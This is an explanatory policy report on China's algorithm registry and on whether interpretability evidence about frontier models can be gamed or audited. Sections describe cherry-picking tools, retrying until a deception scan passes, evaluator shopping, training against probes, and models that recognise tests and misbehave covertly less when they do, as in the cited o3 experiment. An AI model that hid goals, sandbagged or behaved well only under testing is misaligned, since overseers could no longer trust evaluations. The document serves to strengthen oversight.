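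Officials can warn a provider that doesn't file and order it to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most about $14,000. A provider that files false materials can lose its filing and face the same fine. The fine matters less than access to the market, because some app stores now require a filing number before they list a new app. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), a law firm's analysis of the rules, reports that one leading app store removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023 for lacking the required permits. Some local governments also pay companies to file. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offered up to 1 million yuan per registered algorithm, ten times the maximum fine.

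### What companies write under "mechanism"

The Chinese video platform Youku's public notice, *优酷算法推荐服务公示*, describes each algorithm under a heading that translates as "operating mechanism". According to the entry on popular searches, Youku ranks terms by how often all users searched for them on the previous calendar day and displays the top 30, with separate lists for films, series and animation. This is close to a full explanation, since anyone with the search logs could reproduce the main list.

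Youku used the same headings for an assistant built on large language models, which helps people find something to watch when they can describe it only vaguely. Put into English and into order, the mechanism is as follows:

1. A filter checks the user's message for sensitive, pornographic or violent content.
2. A fine-tuned language model converts the message from everyday speech into one of a set of predefined, structured intentions.
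3. Youku's search engine uses that intention to find matching programmes and information about them.
4. A second fine-tuned language model receives the user's message, the search results and a description of the character it should play, such as a film and television assistant called Lili.
5. The second model writes the reply.
6. Because the model's output is partly random, another filter removes replies that are low in quality, sensitive or toxic.

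The entry is clear, and a regulator could learn from it, for example, where the filters are and which component to check when a reply goes wrong. But it describes the system around the two language models, and an engineer could have written it without examining either model's activations. Youku says only that each model puts its inputs through a "feature transformation" to produce its output, which is true of any neural network. Youku doesn't describe what either model learned in training, such as which cues lead the first one to interpret a vague request as a search for a comedy.

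Other companies explain even less. The search app Quark's notice, *夸克智能服务算法及模型备案公示说明*, has a section on the "algorithm mechanism" of its model. The section says that Quark uses a large language model trained with deep neural networks, reinforcement learning and other techniques, and that the model generates information by automatically analysing the user's instructions. It then describes what Quark does with users' data. DeepSeek, which developed some of China's best-known models, has published a statement on its "model mechanism and training methods" that is meant to explain basic principles and how the company trains its models.

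Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, was more specific about its recommendation algorithm in 2022. According to Pekingnology's translation, a model uses people's clicks, viewing time, likes and other behaviour to estimate how likely they are to interact with a given video. The system then adjusts the ranking and adds some random content and unfamiliar categories, so that users don't see only what they already like. Douyin explained what the model predicts and what the system does with the prediction, but not how the model arrives at it.

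The form suits a ranking rule that people wrote, because describing the rule's design can also explain how it works. Companies can still keep the description vague. Sheehan and Du cite Weibo's filing for its list of trending searches, which describes adding three measures of popularity and multiplying the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". They thought an observer who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed this. Even a complete description of a language model's design would leave out most of what determines its output, because the model learned it in training and nobody wrote it down.

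Article 12 of the 2022 provisions only encourages companies to improve the explainability of the rules by which they search, rank, recommend and display content. It uses 可解释性, the usual Chinese term for both explainability and interpretability, which DigiChina translates as "understandability".

### A second filing for generative AI

In January 2023 China extended the filing duty to "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated images, video and voices. These rules distinguish companies that offer a service to the public from those that supply the technology to others. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Bit Wise gives the example of Baidu, which filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and once for its business products.

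The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* followed in August 2023. On paper they add little to the filing duty, since they require providers to conduct a security assessment and file under the 2022 provisions. But they also require a provider under inspection to explain its training data, its labelling rules and the mechanisms of its algorithms when officials ask, and to give the officials technical support.

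This is the closest Chinese law comes to requiring interpretability evidence. A developer that had used a probe to find a deceptive tendency in its model might have to disclose it to an inspector who asked about such tendencies. But the duty to explain doesn't require companies to find out anything new, and they could answer a general question about mechanisms the way Youku did.

The bigger change was in how officials applied the rules. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process between April and June 2024. They said the regulator had introduced a second, much harder filing for generative models alongside the first, with little formal explanation.

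| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| When it happens | Within 10 working days after launch, according to the 2022 provisions | Before launch, in practice |
| What the company submits | A self-assessment, a public summary and details of the company and product | The same kinds of material, plus a service agreement, data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions |
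| What officials check | Mostly whether the filing is complete | How the model responds in repeated tests |

For the second filing, the company gives the provincial regulator test accounts. Officials, or outside agencies working for them, question the model, and the company may have to fine-tune it several times before they are satisfied. One lawyer said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, though this may take some companies a long time. An app that calls a model another company has filed only needs to register with the local office.

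This is black-box testing. The regulator publishes no list of what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected the content of the answers to matter most. The 2023 measures require generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and asking a chatbot political questions is a sensible way to check that. Such questions would be unlikely to reveal a goal that the model hides during tests, but the lawyers gave no indication that officials were looking for one.

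Some Chinese researchers want to go further in this direction. In *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理？* ("How can algorithms be governed inside a 'black box'?"), 张, 闫 and 张 (2024) recorded what recommendation systems showed users and found measurable differences in the results. They propose that regulators test platforms this way on a large scale, without examining the algorithms' inner workings.

A national standard that took effect in 2025 made the requirements for generative AI more formal. According to Pi and colleagues, it is now the main benchmark for the second filing and requires companies to audit training data, monitor outputs and manage risks after release. These controls are useful, but a company can carry them out without knowing how its model represents anything.

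### How closely do officials look?

The registry has grown quickly. The CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022. By November 2025, Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 registered algorithms from 3,787 organisations, and generative AI accounted for almost 88% of them. About three-quarters of the organisations had registered only one.

The regulator counts the second kind of filing separately, and had accepted 190 generative models by August 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245 generative services, along with 955 apps that use a model already on file, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these figures don't show how many models or companies China has. They shouldn't be added to the 5,822, because a company typically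 completes the first filing before it starts the second.

In September and October 2026, 133 generative services completed the filing process, or more than two a day. Provincial offices share the work, but at that rate officials probably can't study many models in depth. In 2024, one lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering a lighter process for lower-risk services.

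There is little direct evidence about what happens in a review. Sheehan and Du mention a report of a meeting at which ByteDance employees "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. That was in the registry's first year, and the regulator may have hired more experts since. About three years later, Pi and colleagues couldn't observe how officials verify technical submissions or whether they have the capacity to do so. The CAC also publishes only the filings it accepts, so outsiders can't tell how often it asks for a better explanation.

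Scholars have disagreed about whether the system amounts to registration or licensing. Bit Wise contrasts Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments, with Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan on public-facing generative models and Zhang on much of the rest. Neither scholar suggests that a weak explanation of a model's mechanism has kept it off the market.

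### Could the same system ask for more?

China's experience suggests that a law can require companies to explain an algorithm's mechanism without producing any interpretability evidence. If Congress or a state legislature copied China's wording, American developers could probably comply with a few paragraphs on transformers, training data and filters, most of which their system cards already contain. To get more, the law would have to require developers to report what they had looked for inside the model and what they had found, as the disclosure clause sketched earlier does. China's regulator has had little reason to ask for this, since its rules are mainly about content and public opinion. A regulator concerned with loss of control might use the same powers to ask for it.

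Sheehan and Du view the registry more favourably, although in 2022 they doubted that interpretability would be good enough for regulators to use soon, if ever, and thought the public filings revealed almost nothing. In their view, Chinese officials "didn't know what they didn't know" before the registry existed. Even a skeletal account of the country's algorithms could help officials see where to ask for more information, and the system gave them "scaffolding" for doing so. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet, which observers often called futile until the government gradually made them work.

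Much of what has happened since fits this prediction. Officials extended the registry from recommendation algorithms to synthetic media and then to chatbots. In 2025 they required labels on AI-generated content. That December they published draft rules that again required registration, this time for AI services that imitate human interaction, and rules on such services took effect in July 2026. One of the 133 services that completed their filings that September and October was a service that imitates human interaction. The regulator also moved from filing after launch to testing before it, although the wording of the filing duty had barely changed. As one lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

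Companies have also disclosed more under pressure. TechNode's *ByteDance's Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) reports that Douyin opened a website in March 2025 explaining the principles of its recommendation system and how it predicts what users will do. At the time, the government was pressing platforms to address problems with their algorithms.

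The CAC could plausibly start asking for interpretability evidence without a new law, either by adding a section to the self-assessment template or by having inspectors request it. This is an advantage over California, where the attorney general would probably need the legislature to act first. But the registry's expansions have so far brought in more services, documents and output testing, and none has required companies to study what their models had learned. The regulator has also been under pressure to ask for less. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing of large models and reduce companies' compliance costs.

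## Would companies optimise the evidence instead of the understanding?

Chinese companies required to explain their algorithms have submitted text that satisfied officials but revealed little about what their models had learned. Readings from a model's internals are harder to tailor to what officials want, but a company could still improve the readings without understanding its model any better. Researchers call this Goodharting, which means improving a measure without improving what it was meant to measure.

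A developer could improve its interpretability evidence without understanding its model any better. It could choose the tool that gives the most favourable results, submit new versions of the model until one passes, or train the model to score well on the measure. This needn't be dishonest, because a team that keeps adjusting a model until the tests stop flagging a problem may sincerely believe it has fixed the problem.

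### Choosing the most flattering picture

Different tools can give very different results on the same models. In *AuditBench*, the best tool found the planted behaviour more than twice as often as honesty steering did. A developer that wanted a clean result could therefore choose honesty steering and still truthfully say it had examined the model's internals.

The nearest precedent is "fairwashing", a term from research on automated decisions about people. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that fears an audit of its unfair model and looks for an explanation that makes the model seem fair. The paper argues that such a company could exploit laws that require an explanation without defining what makes one valid.

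To show that this was possible, they wrote a program called LaundryML. It generates many short lists of if-then rules that imitate the model's decisions, and gives each list a penalty:

penalty = (1 − β) × (share of the model's decisions that the rules fail to reproduce) + β × (unfairness) + λ × (number of rules)

Unfairness is the gap between two groups in how often they get a given decision, and β and λ are weights that the user sets. A higher β gives more weight to looking fair and less to imitating the model closely. The company then picks whichever low-penalty list suits it. Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on census records of 32,561 Americans and records of 6,167 offenders in Florida, and obtained rules that closely imitated unfair models but were considerably less unfair. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later found that such explanations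 also worked for people outside the original group, and even for other models. They concluded that auditors would have trouble detecting these explanations.

A company can also mislead people by choosing among true explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whom a model refuses a loan. Two of the true statements about her case are:

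- The model would have accepted a man with an income of €28,000 who was otherwise like her.
- It would have accepted a woman of 31 with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

A lender that prefers explanations with the fewest changes should give the applicant the first, which changes two facts, rather than the second, which changes three. But the lender can look at both and then announce that it prefers the smallest overall distance on a common scale. The second has a slightly smaller distance, 1.025 compared with 1.044, so the applicant receives that one and never learns that her gender mattered. Both criteria are standard, so an auditor who sees only the announced one has no reason to object.

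Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect this kind of selection, even with full access to the procedure. They recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards. Detection has worked against one well-known attack, in which a biased model detects queries that probably come from an auditor and answers them with a harmless model. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* repeated this attack in a 2026 test of a new metric, which always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. However, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes theoretical work in which detecting fairwashing is computationally intractable under certain assumptions.

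These results transfer only partly to frontier models. Aïvodji, Hinns and their colleagues worked with models that make yes-or-no decisions from a handful of facts about each person, and they showed what a company could do, not that companies do it. LaundryML also substitutes an imitation for the real model, which a developer couldn't do if the evaluator applied a probe to the actual weights. But frontier models are harder to audit in another respect, because an auditor who has a lender's decisions can calculate how unfair they are and ignore the explanation, while nobody can calculate whether a model has a hidden goal. The problem of choice does transfer, because defensible methods can give different answers and the company can choose among them after seeing the results.

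The most direct remedy is to let evaluators choose the tools, but this requires evaluators who know the methods well, and the developer may know best which tool works on its own model. A less demanding remedy is for the developer to file its methods and thresholds before testing. The regulator could also ask for the range of results across all the reasonable tools. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues propose something similar for fairwashing. They would measure the risk by how much unfairness varies among explanations that imitate a model about equally well.

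Anthropic's 2026 framework for federal law includes a good test of selective reporting. Someone who reads a developer's public risk report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has all the developer's information. A report that described only the most reassuring of six scans would fail that test, but an evaluator would need to see the other five to know that.

### Retrying until a version passes

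Suppose a scan misses a certain flaw 20% of the time, and a developer submits five versions of a model that all have the flaw. The scan catches each version with probability 0.8, so it catches all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance that at least one flawed version passes is therefore:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The developer can then release the version that passed. The table gives the same chance for better scans and for more or fewer attempts.

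| Flawed versions submitted | Scan catches 80% | Scan catches 90% | Scan catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 40% |

The calculation assumes that the scan's misses are independent, so that the result for one version doesn't help predict the result for the next. This will often be wrong, because versions of the same model may represent the flaw in similar ways. If the scan would catch either all of the versions or none, the chance of a pass stays at 20% however many the developer submits. If the misses are partly correlated, the chance is between 20% and 67%.

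The chance that at least one of the five flawed versions passes can also be higher than 67%, because developers learn from failures. If the changes they make after each result raise the miss rate from 20% to 30%, then to 40%, 50% and 60%, that chance would be 93%.

A regulator who sees only the pass will misjudge it. In the earlier example of a scan that catches 80% of hidden goals and wrongly flags 5% of harmless models, one clean result reduced the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 2.3%. If the developer had up to five tries and reported only the pass, the chance is about 7%. If a log shows four alarms and then a pass, and the developer did nothing that could have removed the goal, it is over 99%. (These figures assume that either every version has the goal or none does, and that results are independent. Real false alarms would tend to recur on similar versions, so four of them would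 be less damning than this.)

Logging every attempt is therefore valuable and probably inexpensive, although the law would have to define an attempt. A developer that runs probes on all its training transcripts takes millions of readings, so the log could cover only formal scans and changes to training made because of an internal reading. If the law also banned materially misleading statements about evaluations, as Anthropic proposes, a developer that reported the pass and hid the four alarms would risk a penalty.

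Retrying is legitimate if the developer removed the flaw, but the log alone can't show whether that happened. The evaluator could help check by planting a similar flaw in a copy of the version that passed and running the same scan on the copy. If the scan misses the planted flaw, it may have missed the original one too. If it finds the planted flaw, the pass is more credible, although a natural flaw could still be harder to find.

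A developer can also keep the same model and change the evaluator. If five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of missing the flaw, the chance of at least one favourable report is again 67%. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. The agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. Other safeguards include a common industry fund to pay evaluators and a waiting period before they can take jobs with developers.

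Anthropic's framework makes random assignment of evaluators optional. It requires developers to engage at least one qualified evaluator, which seems to leave the choice to them. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. If only two or three organisations qualify, a developer can get to know all of them, and random assignment won't achieve much. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluator they approached, including any they dropped, would be easier to implement immediately.

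### Interpretability as a test set

In a footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei discusses training against the measure and says he wants interpretability to be the test set for alignment. Machine-learning researchers train a model on one set of examples and measure it on another, called the test set, because a model can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything general. In Amodei's analogy, ordinary alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, are the training set. These techniques might teach a model to appear aligned without being aligned, so developers need a check that is kept out of training.

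He concludes that developers should be very hesitant to train production models directly on interpretability outputs such as features or circuits. If training has rewarded a model for a low deception score, a low score no longer gives independent evidence that the model is honest.

The other is that developers shouldn't consult the test too often during one production run. If researchers scan a model, find something worrying, change the training data and scan again, their decisions carry information from the scan into training, even though they haven't trained on it directly. Amodei thinks information gets into training much more slowly this way than through direct training, which seems right. A pass-or-fail verdict gives at most one bit, so twenty verdicts give at most twenty bits, while training on a probe can use a separate score for every transcript.

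He doesn't say how many consultations are too many, and the essay's main comparison makes the limit hard to set. In it, a doctor uses an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribes a drug, then uses another MRI to check whether the drug worked. The doctor has already used the test twice, and it would be perverse to leave a known problem untreated just to keep the test valid.

Anthropic's later practice shows the same tension. When it monitored Claude Mythos 5, it followed Amodei's advice not to train on probe scores. But it also ran probes throughout most of post-training, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to use the test sparingly, unless Anthropic also kept some methods in reserve.

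A regulator could require an outside evaluator to keep some interpretability tools secret for the final examination, while developers use others freely for diagnosis. A developer can't deliberately optimise against a test it doesn't know about. But evaluators would draw most of their methods from public research, and each result would reveal something about the test. A company barred from releasing its model would also reasonably demand to know why. Evaluators could disclose each test once a decision has relied on it and then stop using it, as long as researchers kept supplying new ones.

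### The dispute over training on internals

In February 2026, Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argued for using interpretability during training. Goodfire, a company founded to advance and apply interpretability, wants developers to control what a model learns from each example. Training on arithmetic written in pirate slang, for instance, teaches a model both the arithmetic and the slang, and the developer may want only the arithmetic.

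Goodfire's main evidence was an experiment on hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, as follows:

1. The model wrote long answers to factual questions from a set of about 20,000.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with web search, marked the claims in the answers as supported or false. Probes then learned to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations.
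3. When a probe flagged a claim, the model in training had to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct it.
4. Other probes scored the retraction or correction, and the score became part of the model's reward. These probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without the monitoring system, the trained model produced only 10% fewer. Another 35 percentage points of the reduction came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and the remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 using Gemini with web search.

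Prasad and colleagues checked whether the model had only learned to score better on the probes. The final answers also contained fewer false claims when graded with Gemini. The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so the drop didn't come from the model saying less. The reward probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, although the researchers tested this on only one training run.

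These are encouraging results, but Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so both could share its mistakes. The researchers audited samples by hand to reduce this risk. The monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. The researchers concluded that the model had learned the intended behaviour instead of evading the probe, but they say further training might change that conclusion. A more basic limit is that the results concern factual claims, which anyone can check with a web search. Nobody has an equivalent check for hidden goals, so a developer that trained against a deception probe would have much more trouble telling whether the training had worked.

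Training pressure can make a model's internals less informative, so critics call training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique". In the forum thread *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, one commenter argued that choosing what a model learns would be safe only if developers could interpret every part of the update correctly, which they can't. Another was more hopeful, citing human compassion. People care about a friend's suffering even when they only believe it is happening, so the brain's reward system apparently responds to internal beliefs, and compassion doesn't wear out with age. But that commenter thought a safe version for AI would need a theory that Goodfire probably wasn't developing.

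Goodfire acknowledges that its plan conflicts with using interpretability as a test set. It suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Training tools must use little compute because developers run them constantly, while a final test can use slower, more thorough ones, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model. Many interpretability tools rest on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, and Goodfire concedes that this limits how independent the two sets could be. It calls all such solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before being used near a frontier training run.

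*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post by a Google DeepMind researcher, defends this research. Developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and the author sees no fundamental reason to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. The author also doubts that interpretability is a useful test set yet, because the author trusts no existing lie detector and interpretability's role in Anthropic's system cards is still "experimental and non-load-bearing".

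A critic replied in the comments that developers who train on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the internals. If they train on the internals too, they may have nothing independent left to check. The critic also expected companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone had already proved it damaged their ability to inspect models, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The author answered that "internals" covers many tools, so one could stop working while others still worked, and researchers should find out which.

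The critic's argument is stronger for a company about to train a frontier model, and the author's is stronger for a laboratory experimenting on a small one. The author thinks frontier developers are unlikely to use these techniques soon because changing their training systems would be very inconvenient. One commenter disagreed and estimated the change would take a few days.

A regulator could act before researchers settle this. It could require developers to disclose whether they trained on internal readings and with which tools, then give little weight to evidence from those tools or similar ones. Evaluators could also plant flaws in copies of the finished model to see whether other tools still find them. An outright ban on such training would be harder to write because, as a participant in the same discussion noted, an ordinary reward model, which scores answers during training, can be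 little more than a probe on a language model's final layer.

### Companies can game behavioural tests too

Defenders of interpretability can reply that behavioural tests have the same problems. A developer can choose the most favourable behavioural benchmark, retest until a version passes, or train on questions that resemble the test. The retry calculation is the same for a probe with a 20% miss rate as for a set of honeypots with that miss rate.

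Research on fairness audits supports the reply. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes an "arms race" between companies' ability to fake compliance and auditors' ability to detect it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) cites earlier work in which a company that supplied the data as proof of fairness could fool auditors with a biased sample. That is a good reason for evaluators to choose their own tests, whatever kind of evidence they want. A biased model that answers differently when it detects an auditor resembles a language model that behaves well because it recognises a test. However, a company has to build the auditor detector deliberately, while a language model can learn to recognise tests in training.

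The risk of gaming is a poor reason to prefer behavioural evidence over internal evidence. Logs, undisclosed tests and assigned evaluators would improve both. But developers already train directly on behaviour, and much of the value of internal evidence comes from developers mostly not training on internals. If the law made a low deception score a condition of release, developers would have a strong commercial reason to start training on internals. A duty to disclose the score would give them a weaker reason, unless customers and investors treated the published score as a pass mark.

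## How could outsiders examine a model's internals without leaking secrets?

Most safeguards against gaming depend on an outsider examining the model. An evaluator who can only send it questions can't choose a probe, or plant a flaw in a copy and see whether the developer's scan finds it. Developers have good reasons to hesitate before allowing more access. Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and competitors would like to know how the company built it. But an examiner can study a model's internals without holding a copy of the weights, which makes these concerns easier to address.

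### What each level of access allows

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit, though outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mostly relied on it. Their main argument is that testers who get a harmful answer have shown that the model can fail, but if they get none, they have shown only that it didn't fail on the questions they asked.

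Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. The auditor could compare thousands of answers and still miss the topic on which they differ. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could try to train a probe that detects which side the user claims to be on. If no probe succeeds, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. This is stronger evidence than finding no difference in thousands of answers, although a better probe might have succeeded.

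Each level in the table adds to the one above it, down to full white-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate and can accompany any of these levels.

| Access | What the examiner can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run standard tests, and search by trial and error for inputs that make the model fail |
| Grey-box | Use limited internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next token |
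| De facto white-box | Run probes, steering and extra training on the model while its weights stay on the developer's servers |
| Full white-box | Copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Study the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results |

An auditor with de facto white-box access can't copy the model's weights but can use every other technique that Casper and colleagues list for full white-box access, so the auditor loses very little by not having the weights.

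*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that black-box access still carries fewer risks, but leaves open when an audit needs more access. A reasonable answer is when the case for release depends on what the model would try to do.

Models' awareness of being tested has strengthened this argument since 2024. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it was in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Black-box access doesn't let an evaluator edit a model's reasoning like this. It also doesn't allow the internal methods that Anthropic used to find unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned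 such awareness in only 0.8%.

Apollo Research wants developers to give outside evaluators access to activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect sandbagging or test awareness. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access that the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models already counts activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for in-house evaluators. Apollo would benefit from these rules because its business is evaluating models, but the experiments it cites support its case.

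Parity would spare legislators from deciding which interpretability methods work. An outsider could repeat any steering experiment that the developer had trusted enough to use. However, a developer that never examined its own models' internals wouldn't have to let outsiders examine them either, which would give it another reason not to look.

### What developers want to protect

It is hard to share a model's activations without revealing trade secrets about its architecture. The number of layers and the length of each activation indicate a lot about a model's size, and an examiner usually needs to know both to build a probe. A developer can have the examiner sign a confidentiality agreement to keep these details from competitors, but keeping them from the examiner too makes the examination much harder. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI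 safety push*, a person familiar with such negotiations told Reuters that disputes arise because information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

The weights need stronger protection because their theft could harm the public as well as the company, but an examiner rarely needs to take them away. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, since developers regularly try to hire each other's researchers.

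Interpretability findings can be sensitive even if no weights leak. Knowing how a safeguard works inside a model could help someone weaken it. Findings can also help a competitor improve its product, for example by adopting Goodfire's method of reducing hallucinations with probes.

Researchers have disagreed about how much interpretability research to publish. In a 2023 forum post, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan concluded that the answer depends on the finding. They suggested publishing work widely unless it might greatly advance AI capabilities, in which case it would first go to a few trusted people.

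Publishing interpretability research lets outsiders find its mistakes. Several groups showed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders by testing published methods on open models. If developers kept their best work secret, evaluators would also have worse tools than the companies they examine. But a general insight into how networks learn helps everyone who builds them, including people who don't care about safety, and publication can't be undone. Whether to publish a particular finding depends largely on whether it does more to help people check models or to help them build stronger ones.

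A reporting rule could avoid most of this dispute. The public could learn which kinds of methods a developer used and how often those methods caught planted flaws, while only the evaluator and the regulator would see the details of a particular model's safeguards.

### What the law lets them withhold

State disclosure laws protect secrets in two ways. California's SB 53 lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers also file some material confidentially with the state, including incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, and SB 53 exempts these from public-records requests. New York's and Illinois's laws follow the same template.

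Readers can see from a redaction that something is missing, but they can't tell when a developer has left an interpretability result out of the original document. The states' ban on misleading statements might apply to the omission, but somebody would first have to learn that the result existed.

Under Anthropic's June 2026 framework for federal law, an independent evaluator would read a developer's unredacted risk report and system cards, then publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. The evaluator couldn't disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but could otherwise publish fairly freely, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

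The framework would also give the evaluator access to the developer's most capable models and "reasonable responses" to relevant questions. It doesn't specify access to weights or activations, so a developer could offer an ordinary chat interface and argue that it had complied. One of Anthropic's enforcement options could help by letting a government agency act if an evaluator lacked the time or access for a "high-integrity evaluation". An evaluator could then say publicly that it couldn't judge the risk of losing control of a model without seeing its activations, and the agency would have to decide whether that was true. A statute could avoid this dispute by explicitly requiring access to activations.

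### Ways to run the examination

An evaluator might want to repeat Anthropic's honeypot experiment on a new model by suppressing the model's recognition of tests and seeing whether it misbehaves more. The most flexible arrangement is for the evaluator to work on the developer's machines, in a secure room at the developer's offices, and leave with results but no weights. This is somewhat like nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, examine nuclear facilities in person.

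Visiting auditors will still learn things the company would prefer to keep private. Financial auditors handle the same problem through training, confidentiality clauses and legal rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether, without a law, laboratories could hold auditors to such duties as firmly as they hold employees.

A developer that didn't want visitors near the real model could run the experiment on the evaluator's behalf:

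1. The developer gives the evaluator full access to a mock model, which accepts the same commands as the real one but contains nothing secret.
2. The evaluator writes the experiment and fixes its mistakes on the mock model.
3. The developer checks whether the results could reveal protected information. If it objects, somebody independent decides.
4. The developer runs the experiment on the real model and sends back the results.

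Having the developer run the evaluator's test protects secrets well, but the evaluator has to trust that the developer used the right model and returned every result. Having a representative watch the run would help. The developer also sees the test in advance, so this arrangement works poorly for tests that evaluators want to keep private.

The evaluator could instead send commands over a secure remote interface. Companies have sold similar access for years. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights. Auditors would need more commands, such as applying a probe at a chosen layer or suppressing a direction in the model's activations. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem.

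Examiners who never receive the weights could still calculate them from some results. For example, if an activation of 2 becomes 6 when the model multiplies it by a weight, the weight must be 3. The interface could reduce this risk by returning only summaries, such as one probe score per transcript, and by limiting how much data leaves the server. At 10 megabytes a day, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 274 years. Such a limit protects the weights even if an examiner is dishonest, but it doesn't protect trade secrets, because a valuable fact about an architecture can fit in one sentence.

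### What embedded evaluators have received

Evaluators embedded in a company can have access to its documents and staff as well as its models. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outsiders desks, badges and access to Anthropic's training and safety procedures. According to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026), these outsiders would be able to publish key findings, including what access they did or didn't receive, without editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this with "employee-like access".

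In October Anthropic gave six staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk-assessment teams have. CNA reports that model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information remained off limits. If the architecture exclusion is broad, METR would have trouble running its own interpretability experiments. A shorter CNA report, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says the arrangement allowed redactions of "certain model architecture details", which would be a much smaller obstacle.

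METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work and already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

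OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's description of each. Only the description of Goodfire's work mentions analysing model internals. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will monitor training runs and help fix problems, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

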